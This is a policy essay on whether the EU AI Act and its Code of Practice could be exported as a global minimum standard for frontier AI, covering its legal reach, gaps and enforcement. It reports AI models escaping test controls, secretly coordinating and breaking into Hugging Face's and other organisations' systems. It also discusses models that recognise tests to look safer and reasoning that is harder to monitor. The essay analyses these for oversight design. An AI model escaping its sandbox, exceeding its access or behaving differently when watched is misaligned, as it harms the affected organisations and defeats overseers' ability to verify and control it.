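Legislatures have copied the Act much less than they copied the GDPR. In 2025, CEPA found that Peru had two AI laws that echoed the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches.

That count has changed little, and it overstated Canada's progress, because Canada's bill had already lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026. Peru went further in September 2025, when its government issued detailed rules under the first of its AI laws, listing prohibited and high-risk uses, though the analysts CEPA cites doubted that Peru had the oversight to enforce its laws.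 Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Privacy Laws & Business counts Chile among the countries following the Act, but Chile's bill had not passed by July 2026 either.

Other countries have borrowed selectively from the Act. South Korea's law uses the language of risk and transparency, but CEPA notes that it requires no heavy inspection before launch and caps fines at 30 million won, or about €21,000. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most single-market law, so its decision is weak evidence of what countries that are free to refuse will do.

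Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the Act. The concept has since spread to other countries' guidance and strategies, but three quarters of the binding instruments in the study's sample don't define it. California's law on frontier models doesn't follow the Act either and uses its own categories of harm.

EU product rules have sometimes spread much further. Kullas and colleagues cite a study of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia and Kazakhstan. The bloc and its members had adopted more than 30 sets of sector rules based on EU directives and 5,830 product standards identical to the EU's. The AI Act is much newer, and Europe is still writing its standards, so other countries have less to copy. In the same survey, about 70 percent of companies thought that EU influence on international standards helped spread its product rules,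 while 50 percent thought the strictness of the rules did. If that is also true of AI, the late standards may have reduced the Act's influence.

CEPA gives several reasons for the weak response, including the Act's complexity and the cost of meeting its requirements before launch. It overstates the cost in saying that start-ups must pay auditors first, since most providers of high-risk systems in the Annex III areas may assess themselves. The lack of a reward for copying the Act probably matters more. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, said in 2022 that standards inspired by European values tend to become global ones. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) replies that unequal power often drives other countries to adopt EU rules. The Act's record fits that explanation fairly well, since few countries have copied it and the EU can't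 offer them anything like the GDPR's easier data transfers in return.

### A forecast from 2022

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted in 2022 that the Act would affect some products worldwide but would not set a comprehensive global standard. It considered how companies build and sell different kinds of AI, and whether other governments would copy the law.

| Subject | Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
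|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Strong effect worldwide, though foreign companies and governments would help shape the standards | Untested, because these duties start in August 2028 |
| Hiring, credit and education | Strong effect on international platforms, weak effect on local tools | Untested, because these duties start in December 2027 |
| Chatbot disclosure | Notices on most websites worldwide, less certain in apps | In force since August 2026, too recently to judge |
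| Laws in other countries | Moderate influence | Few close copies |

Brookings used LinkedIn to explain why platforms differ from local tools. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users in many countries, so its owner, Microsoft, cannot easily separate out a European part and apply the Act only to that. A company that builds CV-screening software for individual employers already makes separate models for different jobs and languages. It might keep automatic logs everywhere because they add little expense once the code is written, but it has less reason to pay for human oversight or careful data cleaning outside the EU.

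The forecast for chatbots is less certain. Brookings expected companies to show the notice to everyone because it is so easy to add, but they can just as easily leave it out where it reduces sales. If a retailer sells €50 million of goods a year through its chatbot outside Europe, and 2 percent of those sales disappear once customers know they are talking to a machine, the retailer loses €1 million a year in sales by showing the notice worldwide.

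Brookings was right to expect limited copying of the Act in other countries' laws, but most of its predictions about companies remain untested. It also didn't consider the separate duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. Those duties are now the strongest reason to expect the Act to have worldwide influence. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) also found the effect less apparent for AI than for earlier digital services, such as e-commerce and social media.

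### Copying the method without the rights

Even if more countries copied the Act, people's rights might not be much better protected. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the Act to spread and warned that its weaknesses would spread with it. The EU has a general power under its treaties to harmonise rules for the single market, but it cannot legislate solely to protect fundamental rights. The drafters therefore used the methods of product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity.

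Almada and Radu argue that this method misses some violations of rights, including those that nobody can express in numbers and those that build up from many small harms. Hiring offers an example. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which uses a different CV screener that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject this person is

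0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If all ten employers use the same screener and it makes the same mistake every time, one applicant in ten is wrongly shut out of all ten jobs. An assessment of the product would find a 10 percent error rate whether or not the same applicants were rejected each time.

In the EU, that applicant can also turn to data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the courts. A country that copied only the Act's high-risk chapter would get the risk documentation without those protections, unless it had its own. Almada and Radu add that companies and private standards bodies would decide, largely out of public view, much of what the rights mean in practice.

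They also worried that the EU would weaken the Council of Europe's convention on AI, then still under negotiation, by pushing it towards the Act's approach. Such a treaty could make the Act's weaknesses harder to correct later. Switzerland, by contrast, intends to apply the convention by changing existing laws, partly to protect fundamental rights, and to leave out most of the Act's product rules, according to CEPA.

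The side effect is still mostly a prediction because so few countries have copied the Act. It also matters more for hiring tools than for a minimum standard on frontier models, because product safety law can deal more easily with deaths from a pathogen than with discrimination. Estimating the probability of such deaths would still be very hard.

### Observations that would settle the matter

The claim about frontier developers is fairly easy to test. Researchers could send the same thousand dangerous requests to a model from accounts in Germany and Brazil. If the model refused 980 requests in Germany and 975 in Brazil, the developer would be applying much the same safeguards in both countries. If the model refused only 700 in Brazil, the safeguards there would be weaker. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the versions sold to businesses, which may have different filters.

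Equal results still wouldn't prove that the Act was responsible, since the developer might have used the same safeguards without it. Comparing models from before and after August 2026, when fines became possible, would help, as would comparing Meta, which refused to sign the Code, with developers that signed it. Launch dates also matter, because if developers regularly released models in the United States months before Europe and finished their risk assessments in between, the first users would get little protection from European rules.

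One documented case in which the Commission's enforcement changed a safeguard outside Europe would be stronger evidence than all 96 citations. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. If either company changes a safeguard in response, outside testers can check whether users in Brazil and Kenya also get the change.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO could improve their data by asking companies where each policy applies, for example whether a human reviews hiring decisions in Jakarta as well as in Berlin. Their next survey could also show whether companies outside the EU cited the Act mainly because a deadline was near. If they did, fewer should cite it now that the high-risk rules have been postponed. After December 2027, researchers could compare the CV screeners that a company sells inside and outside the EU.

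Brazil is probably the most informative case for legislatures. Brookings expected companies that already follow European rules to oppose foreign laws that conflict with those rules. If such companies support binding tests in Brazil because they already carry them out for Europe, the European law will have spread much as the theory predicts. If the bill fails, developers will still decide whether Brazilians get any European safeguards.

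## Whether the Act covers the dangers a minimum standard is meant for

Wherever European rules spread, they protect people only against the dangers they cover. Advocates of a minimum standard worry mainly about harms that cross borders, such as engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Act addresses a much wider range of harms, many of them domestic, but excludes military use and much of the work on models before release.

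### Nine kinds of malicious use

The most direct test of the Act's coverage is *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. It compares the Act with nine kinds of malicious use, meaning the use of AI with intent to cause harm. The author drew the list from AI safety organisations, policy reports, academic work and known incidents, then looked for provisions that deal with each kind. The test excludes accidents and attacks on AI systems themselves. The conclusions are one analyst's judgement, made without a scoring scale, but anyone can check them against the law.

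Elcano found that the Act barely covers four of the nine dangers. Only its general duties on models with systemic risk, such as risk management and incident reporting, address biological and chemical weapons. Much the same duties apply to rogue AI that somebody releases on purpose, such as ChaosGPT, an autonomous program with destructive goals. The Act excludes autonomous weapons. Its limits on predictive policing restrain governments a little, but it does nothing about the concentration of AI in a few companies.

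Elcano considers four other dangers partly covered: disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyberattacks. The Act bans some manipulative techniques and requires labels on chatbots and deepfakes. But a labeled chatbot can still exploit a person's weaknesses for weeks, and fraudsters won't label their messages. On cyberattacks, the Act does more to protect AI systems than to protect others from attacks that use AI.

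Of these dangers, the Act extensively covers only state surveillance and oppression, through its bans on social scoring and on some predictive policing and biometric practices. Calling this coverage extensive is a little generous, because police have wide exceptions and the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, which leaves out much of what intelligence services do.

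### What the Code and the Omnibus change

Elcano judged the Act's own provisions while the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal. Several of its verdicts become more favourable when the assessment includes the Code of Practice and the final Omnibus.

| Danger | Elcano's verdict | With the Code and the final Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Almost uncovered | Covered for frontier models, but not for specialised biology tools |
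| Rogue AI released on purpose | Almost uncovered | Partly covered, since signatories must consider loss of control |
| Autonomous weapons and military use | Almost uncovered | No change |
| Concentration of power | Almost uncovered | Little change; the Code mentions it only as an example |
| Disinformation and persuasion | Partly covered | Better for manipulation on a large scale |
| Fake and abusive content | Partly covered | Much better for intimate images and child abuse material |
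| Fraud and scams | Partly covered | Little change |
| Cyberattacks | Partly covered | Covered for frontier models |
| State surveillance and oppression | Well covered | No change |

Elcano is right that the Act's duties on weapons are generic, but the Code makes its biggest improvement here by committing signatories to testing whether a model makes weapons easier to build. Companies that haven't signed also have duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

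Elcano's criticism is still partly right. One of the dangers it raises is the misuse of drug-discovery AI, which could help someone design a toxin. A model that only designs molecules and can't generate language or pictures is not a general-purpose model under the AI Office's test, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it, however dangerous it is. The Code also helps only those who adopt it, so a country that copied the Act without the Code would get a duty to assess systemic risks but not the list of four risks that every developer must consider.

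Elcano named non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material as serious omissions from the Act, and expected the Omnibus to narrow it further. Lawmakers instead widened the Act on this point by adding the ban on nudification apps. The Act still applies little more than a labelling rule to voice impersonation and most other forms of fraud.

### Laws that an importing country would lack

Many of the gaps were deliberate. Bioweapons, fraud and hacking were crimes in Europe long before AI, and the drafters didn't want to forbid them twice. They also relied on newer EU laws. According to Elcano, the Digital Services Act covers part of the danger from persuasive AI, a directive covers some intimate images, the Cyber Resilience Act helps against cyberattacks, and the Digital Markets Act limits corporate power. Elcano thinks this makes sense inside the EU but doubts that other countries will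 adopt all of these laws. A country that copied only the AI Act would require labels on chatbots but might have no law on the platforms that spread their output.

This is a good argument against exporting the whole Act, but a weaker one against a narrow minimum. Most countries already punish murder, fraud and hacking, so Kenya wouldn't need European criminal law to use European rules on frontier models. Laws on the power of large platforms are rarer, but they deal with dangers that a narrow minimum would leave to national governments.

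Criminal law mostly applies after the harm, though, and Elcano argues that AI weakens it as a deterrent by making crimes easier and more tempting. The Act restrains malicious users mainly through the companies that supply them. Someone who writes blackmail letters at home with a chatbot is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act. Elcano calls this a problematic gap but concedes that closing it would take large-scale surveillance. A minimum standard could accept the same limit, since governments can supervise a few developers much more easily than everyone who uses their models.

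The Act's coverage then depends heavily on which misuse a developer has to anticipate. The Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Elcano expects companies to exploit the vagueness of that phrase. OpenAI, for example, has argued in court that using ChatGPT for self-harm is misuse for which it is not responsible. The Code leaves less room for such arguments about the gravest dangers. It names attempts to make a nerve agent, so a signatory can hardly call them unforeseeable.

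### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can cause harm without anyone misusing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models were meant to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. Some looked for answers to tasks they couldn't solve, and in doing so they got into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

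Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. An internal team had seen models reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the models were communicating.

OpenAI lost control of a test, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents. A standard that applies only from the day of release would not cover such incidents.

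### Two readings of the Act

Reporters found it unclear whether the Act applied to the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, and this model was never put on the market.

The Act's wording gives this narrow reading considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before release, as a legal commentary on Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes. The Act also defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting the break-in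 to the AI Office. Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In a statement to Tech Policy Press, which Soares quotes, it said the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the developer retires it. An unnamed official was more cautious, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

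The Commission's reading is stronger for a model intended for European customers. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. These provisions would make little sense if every duty began only when the model went on sale.

The narrow reading is stronger for a model that its developer never intends to release. Putting a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI didn't supply this one to Hugging Face. Similarly, a carmaker whose prototype breaks through a test track's fence and hits a house has caused damage without selling a car. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to regulate laboratories, but it doesn't show that the Act already regulates them.

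One of two ways around the problem is to treat some internal use as release. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission's guidelines do this if a company uses a model in internal processes that are essential to a product for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A research model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might therefore count. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four routes by which the Act might cover internal use and the objections to them. It is harder to treat a model as released if a company only trains and tests it.

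The other way is to focus on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, the duties applied to it, and its smaller part in the break-in may have been enough to require a report. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A future incident might involve only unreleased models.

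The EU's courts may eventually settle the question for Europe. A minimum standard could avoid it by applying its duties from the start of training, wherever the model is meant to end up. Küsters recommends aviation as an example because its accident investigations cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

### Warnings that count as incidents

Even if the Act covers a model, its developer mostly has to report harm, not warning signs. This requirement can miss incidents like one in 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the episode didn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach and serious harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American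 transparency laws wouldn't cover such events either.

OpenAI later filed a report with the EU about the wiki, but an earlier warning would have been more useful. Suppose a rule had required developers to report within five days of seeing a model leave its test environment, whether or not it did any harm. OpenAI's team saw models reach the internet in late May, so the AI Office would have heard by early June, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI's managers did, but it could have asked whether other developers had seen the same thing.

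In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, two EU advisory bodies, one on science and one on ethics, have since called for independent evaluations and for learning from near misses. A minimum standard would have to define near misses narrowly, because models routinely try small shortcuts in tests. Requiring reports only when a model gains unauthorised access to the internet or to another organisation's systems would avoid most trivial reports.

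### Military models

Elcano attributes the Act's exclusion of military AI to the EU's division of powers, which leaves defence and national security to the member states. That reason doesn't apply to an agreement between states, because the governments negotiating it control their own armed forces. Their reluctance to let foreigners inspect military AI is a more serious obstacle. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence, and Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their proposal.

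The Act's exclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a frontier model that a company sells to the public stays under Article 55 even if an army also buys it. The exclusion leaves a gap when a government trains its own model or pays a company for one that nobody else may use. Such a model could escape its operators as a commercial one could, and a thief who copied it could use it against any country. Strict civilian rules might widen the gap by giving governments a reason to move risky work into defence programmes.

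A global standard with the Act's military exclusion would therefore be a civilian standard, and wouldn't protect against every frontier model. Governments could still promise to protect their military models against theft and escape, and to warn each other at once if one got out. Neither promise would require them to open military laboratories to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise to warn each other in 1971, when they agreed to give immediate notice of nuclear accidents that could risk war. Governments couldn't easily check whether others were protecting their models, but one whose model had escaped would have a strong interest in warning its neighbours, because they might otherwise mistake the damage for an attack.

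### European choices that a minimum can leave out

The Act also contains many rules that a safety minimum doesn't need, because they address harms that mostly stay in the country where the system is used. These include the bans on inferring emotions at work and on using biometric data to guess someone's race or beliefs, and the rules on CV screening, credit scoring and exams.

Elcano links the Act's strong coverage of surveillance to the prominence of the issue in European politics and the example of authoritarian governments, notably China's. Repeating the Act's surveillance bans in a minimum standard would give China another reason to stay out without making anyone safer from a pathogen. People under an oppressive government can't count on it to protect them, which is a good reason to pursue the bans through human rights agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention. But making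 the bans a condition of cooperation on pathogens could keep out a country the agreement badly needs.

A minimum standard can also leave out copyright policies and chatbot labels, because they mainly protect publishers and consumers. The ban on sexual images of children is harder to leave out, because the images cross borders and governments broadly agree that they should be illegal. But small image models can produce them too, so a rule limited to frontier developers would miss many of the tools. A separate agreement would suit that problem better.

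The EU hasn't settled what its product rules should cover. According to Ståhl and Romani, it removed machinery from the direct high-risk duties after lobbying by parts of the industry. A country that had copied the original list would already have different rules from the EU's.

### Which duties would transfer

The table sorts the Act and the Code by their use for a minimum standard on frontier models.

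| Provision | Use in a minimum standard | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Transfers as it stands | It doesn't depend on other EU law |
| Protection of models against theft | Transfers as it stands | A stolen model is dangerous everywhere |
| The Code's four named dangers | Transfer as they stand | All four can cross borders |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Needs changing | Add tests of capability and review the number regularly |
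| Risk limits that each company sets | Need changing | Governments should agree on at least a few common limits |
| Outside evaluation | Needs changing | Make it compulsory and narrow the exceptions |
| Incident reports | Need changing | Include escapes and other near misses |
| Clear duties for models that nobody releases | Missing | Start the duties when training begins |
| Duties for specialised biology models | Missing | Define them by what they can do, since they may need little compute |
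| Duties for military frontier models | Missing | Require at least security and a warning after an escape |
| High-risk product rules, biometric bans, copyright and labels | Leave to national law or other agreements | Most of the harm is domestic or has little to do with catastrophic risk |

Common risk limits would be the hardest change to negotiate. Governments would have to agree, for example, on how much help with a pathogen is too much, a decision the Code leaves to each company. The change for unreleased models is easier to draft but would require more of the countries that host developers, because laboratories that now answer mainly to their own management would have to consider foreign governments' concerns.

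Much of what other countries could adopt comes from the Code, which is voluntary in Europe. A government that wanted the same protection would have to make a chapter of the Code legally binding, which the EU itself has not done.

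## Whether a common standard could be enforced

Copying the Code's safety chapter into law would change little if nobody checked whether companies complied. The EU is the obvious test case because, of the safety bodies Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, only its AI Office had the power to act on what it learned. The Office gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so there is about four months of evidence.

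### From a letter to a recall

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists these powers by article of the Act. The mildest is the power to request information under Article 91. The AI Office asks a provider for documents or answers, explains why it wants them and sets a deadline. A provider that sends false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

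If the provider's answers are not enough to establish whether it is complying, Article 92 allows the Office to test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can demand access through the customer interface or deeper access, including to the source code. According to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

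Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of an AI model to meet its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a company that breaks the rules, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is

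0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The fixed sum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3 percent would be €9 million, so the limit is €15 million, which is 5 percent of its turnover.

A fine of €1.5 billion may still be too small to deter a large developer. If rushing a model to market earns the company an extra €2 billion, it comes out €500 million ahead even if the Commission catches it and imposes the maximum fine. Withdrawal from the European market would cost the company more, at €7.5 billion in revenue a year if Europe provides 15 percent of its revenue, the lowest of the rough estimates of Europe's share of the AI market.

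But withdrawal also hurts the developer's European customers. The Singaporean company might have built its CV screener on the withdrawn model, and hospitals and banks might depend on that model too. Officials will hesitate to withdraw a product that thousands of businesses use, and the developer knows this. The threat of withdrawal is most believable before a model launches in Europe, when nobody there depends on it yet.

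### Four months of letters

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, didn't name the companies.

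In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about break-ins by their models over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations.

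The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The EU could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The case could depend on whether the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, which would reopen the dispute over unreleased models.

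The Commission has so far used only its mildest power. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must be able to defend its decisions in court, and the Irish authority took far longer over many of its GDPR cases. But frontier developers replace their models within months. An investigation that takes two years may end with an order about a model that hardly anyone still uses, though a large fine could influence how the company treats its next one.

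### Forty people

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. That complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but the Office still depended on the company to tell it.

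The AI Office also has few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that would use the new powers. In September a New York Times article, summarised by Uuk, put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and called the Act a "cautionary tale". McNeil reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office, though these may be much the same team. Forty people would be fewer than two for each of the Code's 21 full signatories, and they would also have to cover Meta and the Chinese developers. Some signatories have no model with systemic risk, however, so the shortage is less severe than this ratio suggests.

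AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, and predicts that a team of the present size will rely on complaints instead of regular inspections. More posts would help only if the Commission could fill them. Developers also want to hire the people who know how to test frontier models, and usually offer them much more money.

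The open letter from CeSIA and two other groups in support of Canada's board also covers what the staff should do. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about training compute and test results.

The Commission has publicly answered complaints about enforcement by saying that enforcement has begun. Virkkunen said in October that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps", and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But by late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen the rules, given the possible costs if other countries don't follow.

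National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, which they were due to do by August 2025. Most of the Act's product rules depend on these authorities. A narrow minimum standard would avoid this problem, since one well-staffed office could supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

### What an inspector would have to check

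Verifying a developer's claims is harder for some duties than for others.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What requires the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how many chips a data centre has and how much power it uses | What the chips were computing |
| Test results | How the released version behaves | How the version with the fewest safeguards behaves, and which tests the company left out |
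| Security | Whether stolen parameters turn up for sale | Whether defences withstand a trained team of attackers |
| Incidents | Break-ins that a victim notices | Escapes and near misses inside the company |

Compute is the easiest to check because it requires large buildings full of chips. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Its data centre has 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training should have taken

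(9 × 10²⁴) ÷ (5 × 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 450,000 seconds

or a little over five days. If electricity records show the data centre running at full power for two months, the developer has some explaining to do. It may have a good explanation, because the same chips can serve customers or run failed experiments. Only the company's own logs can settle the question, and an inspector needs to know that nobody has edited them.

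Test results depend on choices that look technical, such as how to count refusals. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose another model gets 100 such tasks, completes 30, refuses 50 and fails at 20. It scores 80 percent by OpenAI's method, 30 percent if refusals count as failures, and 60 percent if they are left out. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, but if a common standard set a limit of 50 percent and left the method open, the developer could pass by counting refusals as failures.

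Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to require developers to explain each choice. Officials could then see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest. She doesn't want the Office to prescribe the choices, because the technology changes too fast. Her proposal would make bad choices easier to spot, but an inspector who found one would still have no rule to enforce. For the few dangers a minimum standard would cover, governments could probably agree on how to count a refusal.

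Security is hard to judge from documents because a company can describe excellent defences and still leave a password in a shared file. The best check is to pay a skilled team to try to break in, with the company's permission. If the team fails, that shows only that this team did not get in on this occasion.

Incidents with an outside victim are harder to hide. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. An escape that harms nobody outside the company has no outside witness, so inspectors depend on logs and on employees willing to talk. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on somebody else's model. Because the office has a staff of only forty, a few well-informed company employees may tell it more than its own inspections do.

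More access would help with all four. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Inspectors who worked there every day could watch tests as they happened, but they might grow too friendly with the people they supervise. American laboratories could also refuse to let foreign officials in, and the US government might well support them.

### Models that recognise a test

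A safety test is useful only if the AI model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Car regulators learned this from Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that could detect a laboratory test. The cars used their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference only because they had measured the exhaust while the cars were being driven on the road.

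Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial and its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests. If training has also rewarded it for good behaviour in tests, it may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5 percent of tasks when it treats the situation as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the inspectors' trials, they will observe shortcuts in

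0.10 × 5 percent = 0.5 percent

of trials. A standard with a limit of 1 percent would pass this model, although its true rate is five times the limit. In 100,000 real tasks, the inspectors would expect 500 shortcuts and the public would get 5,000.

Such errors would also distort comparisons between companies. A model that is better at spotting tests looks safer than an equally risky rival, and a developer gets better results from clumsy tests than from realistic ones. Rules based on test scores can therefore reward developers for something other than safety unless someone else designs the tests.

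Inspectors' remedies include building tests from real past tasks, checking samples of ordinary use after release, and reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, as Martino Lena recounts. The company released the model anyway and treated its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, as the main safeguard. Inspectors would find that safeguard hard to verify, because much of the evidence for a model's alignment comes from tests that the model may recognise.

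This problem affects tests of dangerous knowledge less. A model could hide its ability to design a pathogen, but testers can briefly retrain it on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities it didn't show at first. To do this, they need access to the model's parameters, or at least the developer's cooperation.

### A network without powers

Governments can already work together on better tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

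The network's institutes compare methods and run tests together. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, partly to see how well it handled different languages. They didn't need permission because anyone could download the model. This work matters for a common standard because a pass in Singapore should mean the same as a pass in Canada. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories recognise that the network can make results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. This could give Kenya access to results that it has too few specialists to produce itself.

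The network cannot require a developer to submit a model, a member to adopt a method, or anyone to delay a release. Its members have only the powers their own countries give them, and most have none.

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced in the world, yet reports in September 2026 suggested that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A few days after Anthropic withheld one of these models, Mythos 5.1, its chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic was free to decide both whether to share the model and whether to admit the evaluators.

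The easiest improvement would be for each member to pass a law letting its institute demand access to any frontier model sold in its country. The network could then divide the work, with one institute testing for cyberattacks and another for help with pathogens, and the members could accept each other's results as they do aircraft certificates. They would first have to agree on how to protect trade secrets. They would also need a rule for publishing results, because a detailed description of how a model helps with a pathogen is itself dangerous.

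### Without Washington

The US government rejects common rules, so any standard agreed soon would have to work without it. The standard could still be useful, because American companies can follow rules that their government opposes.

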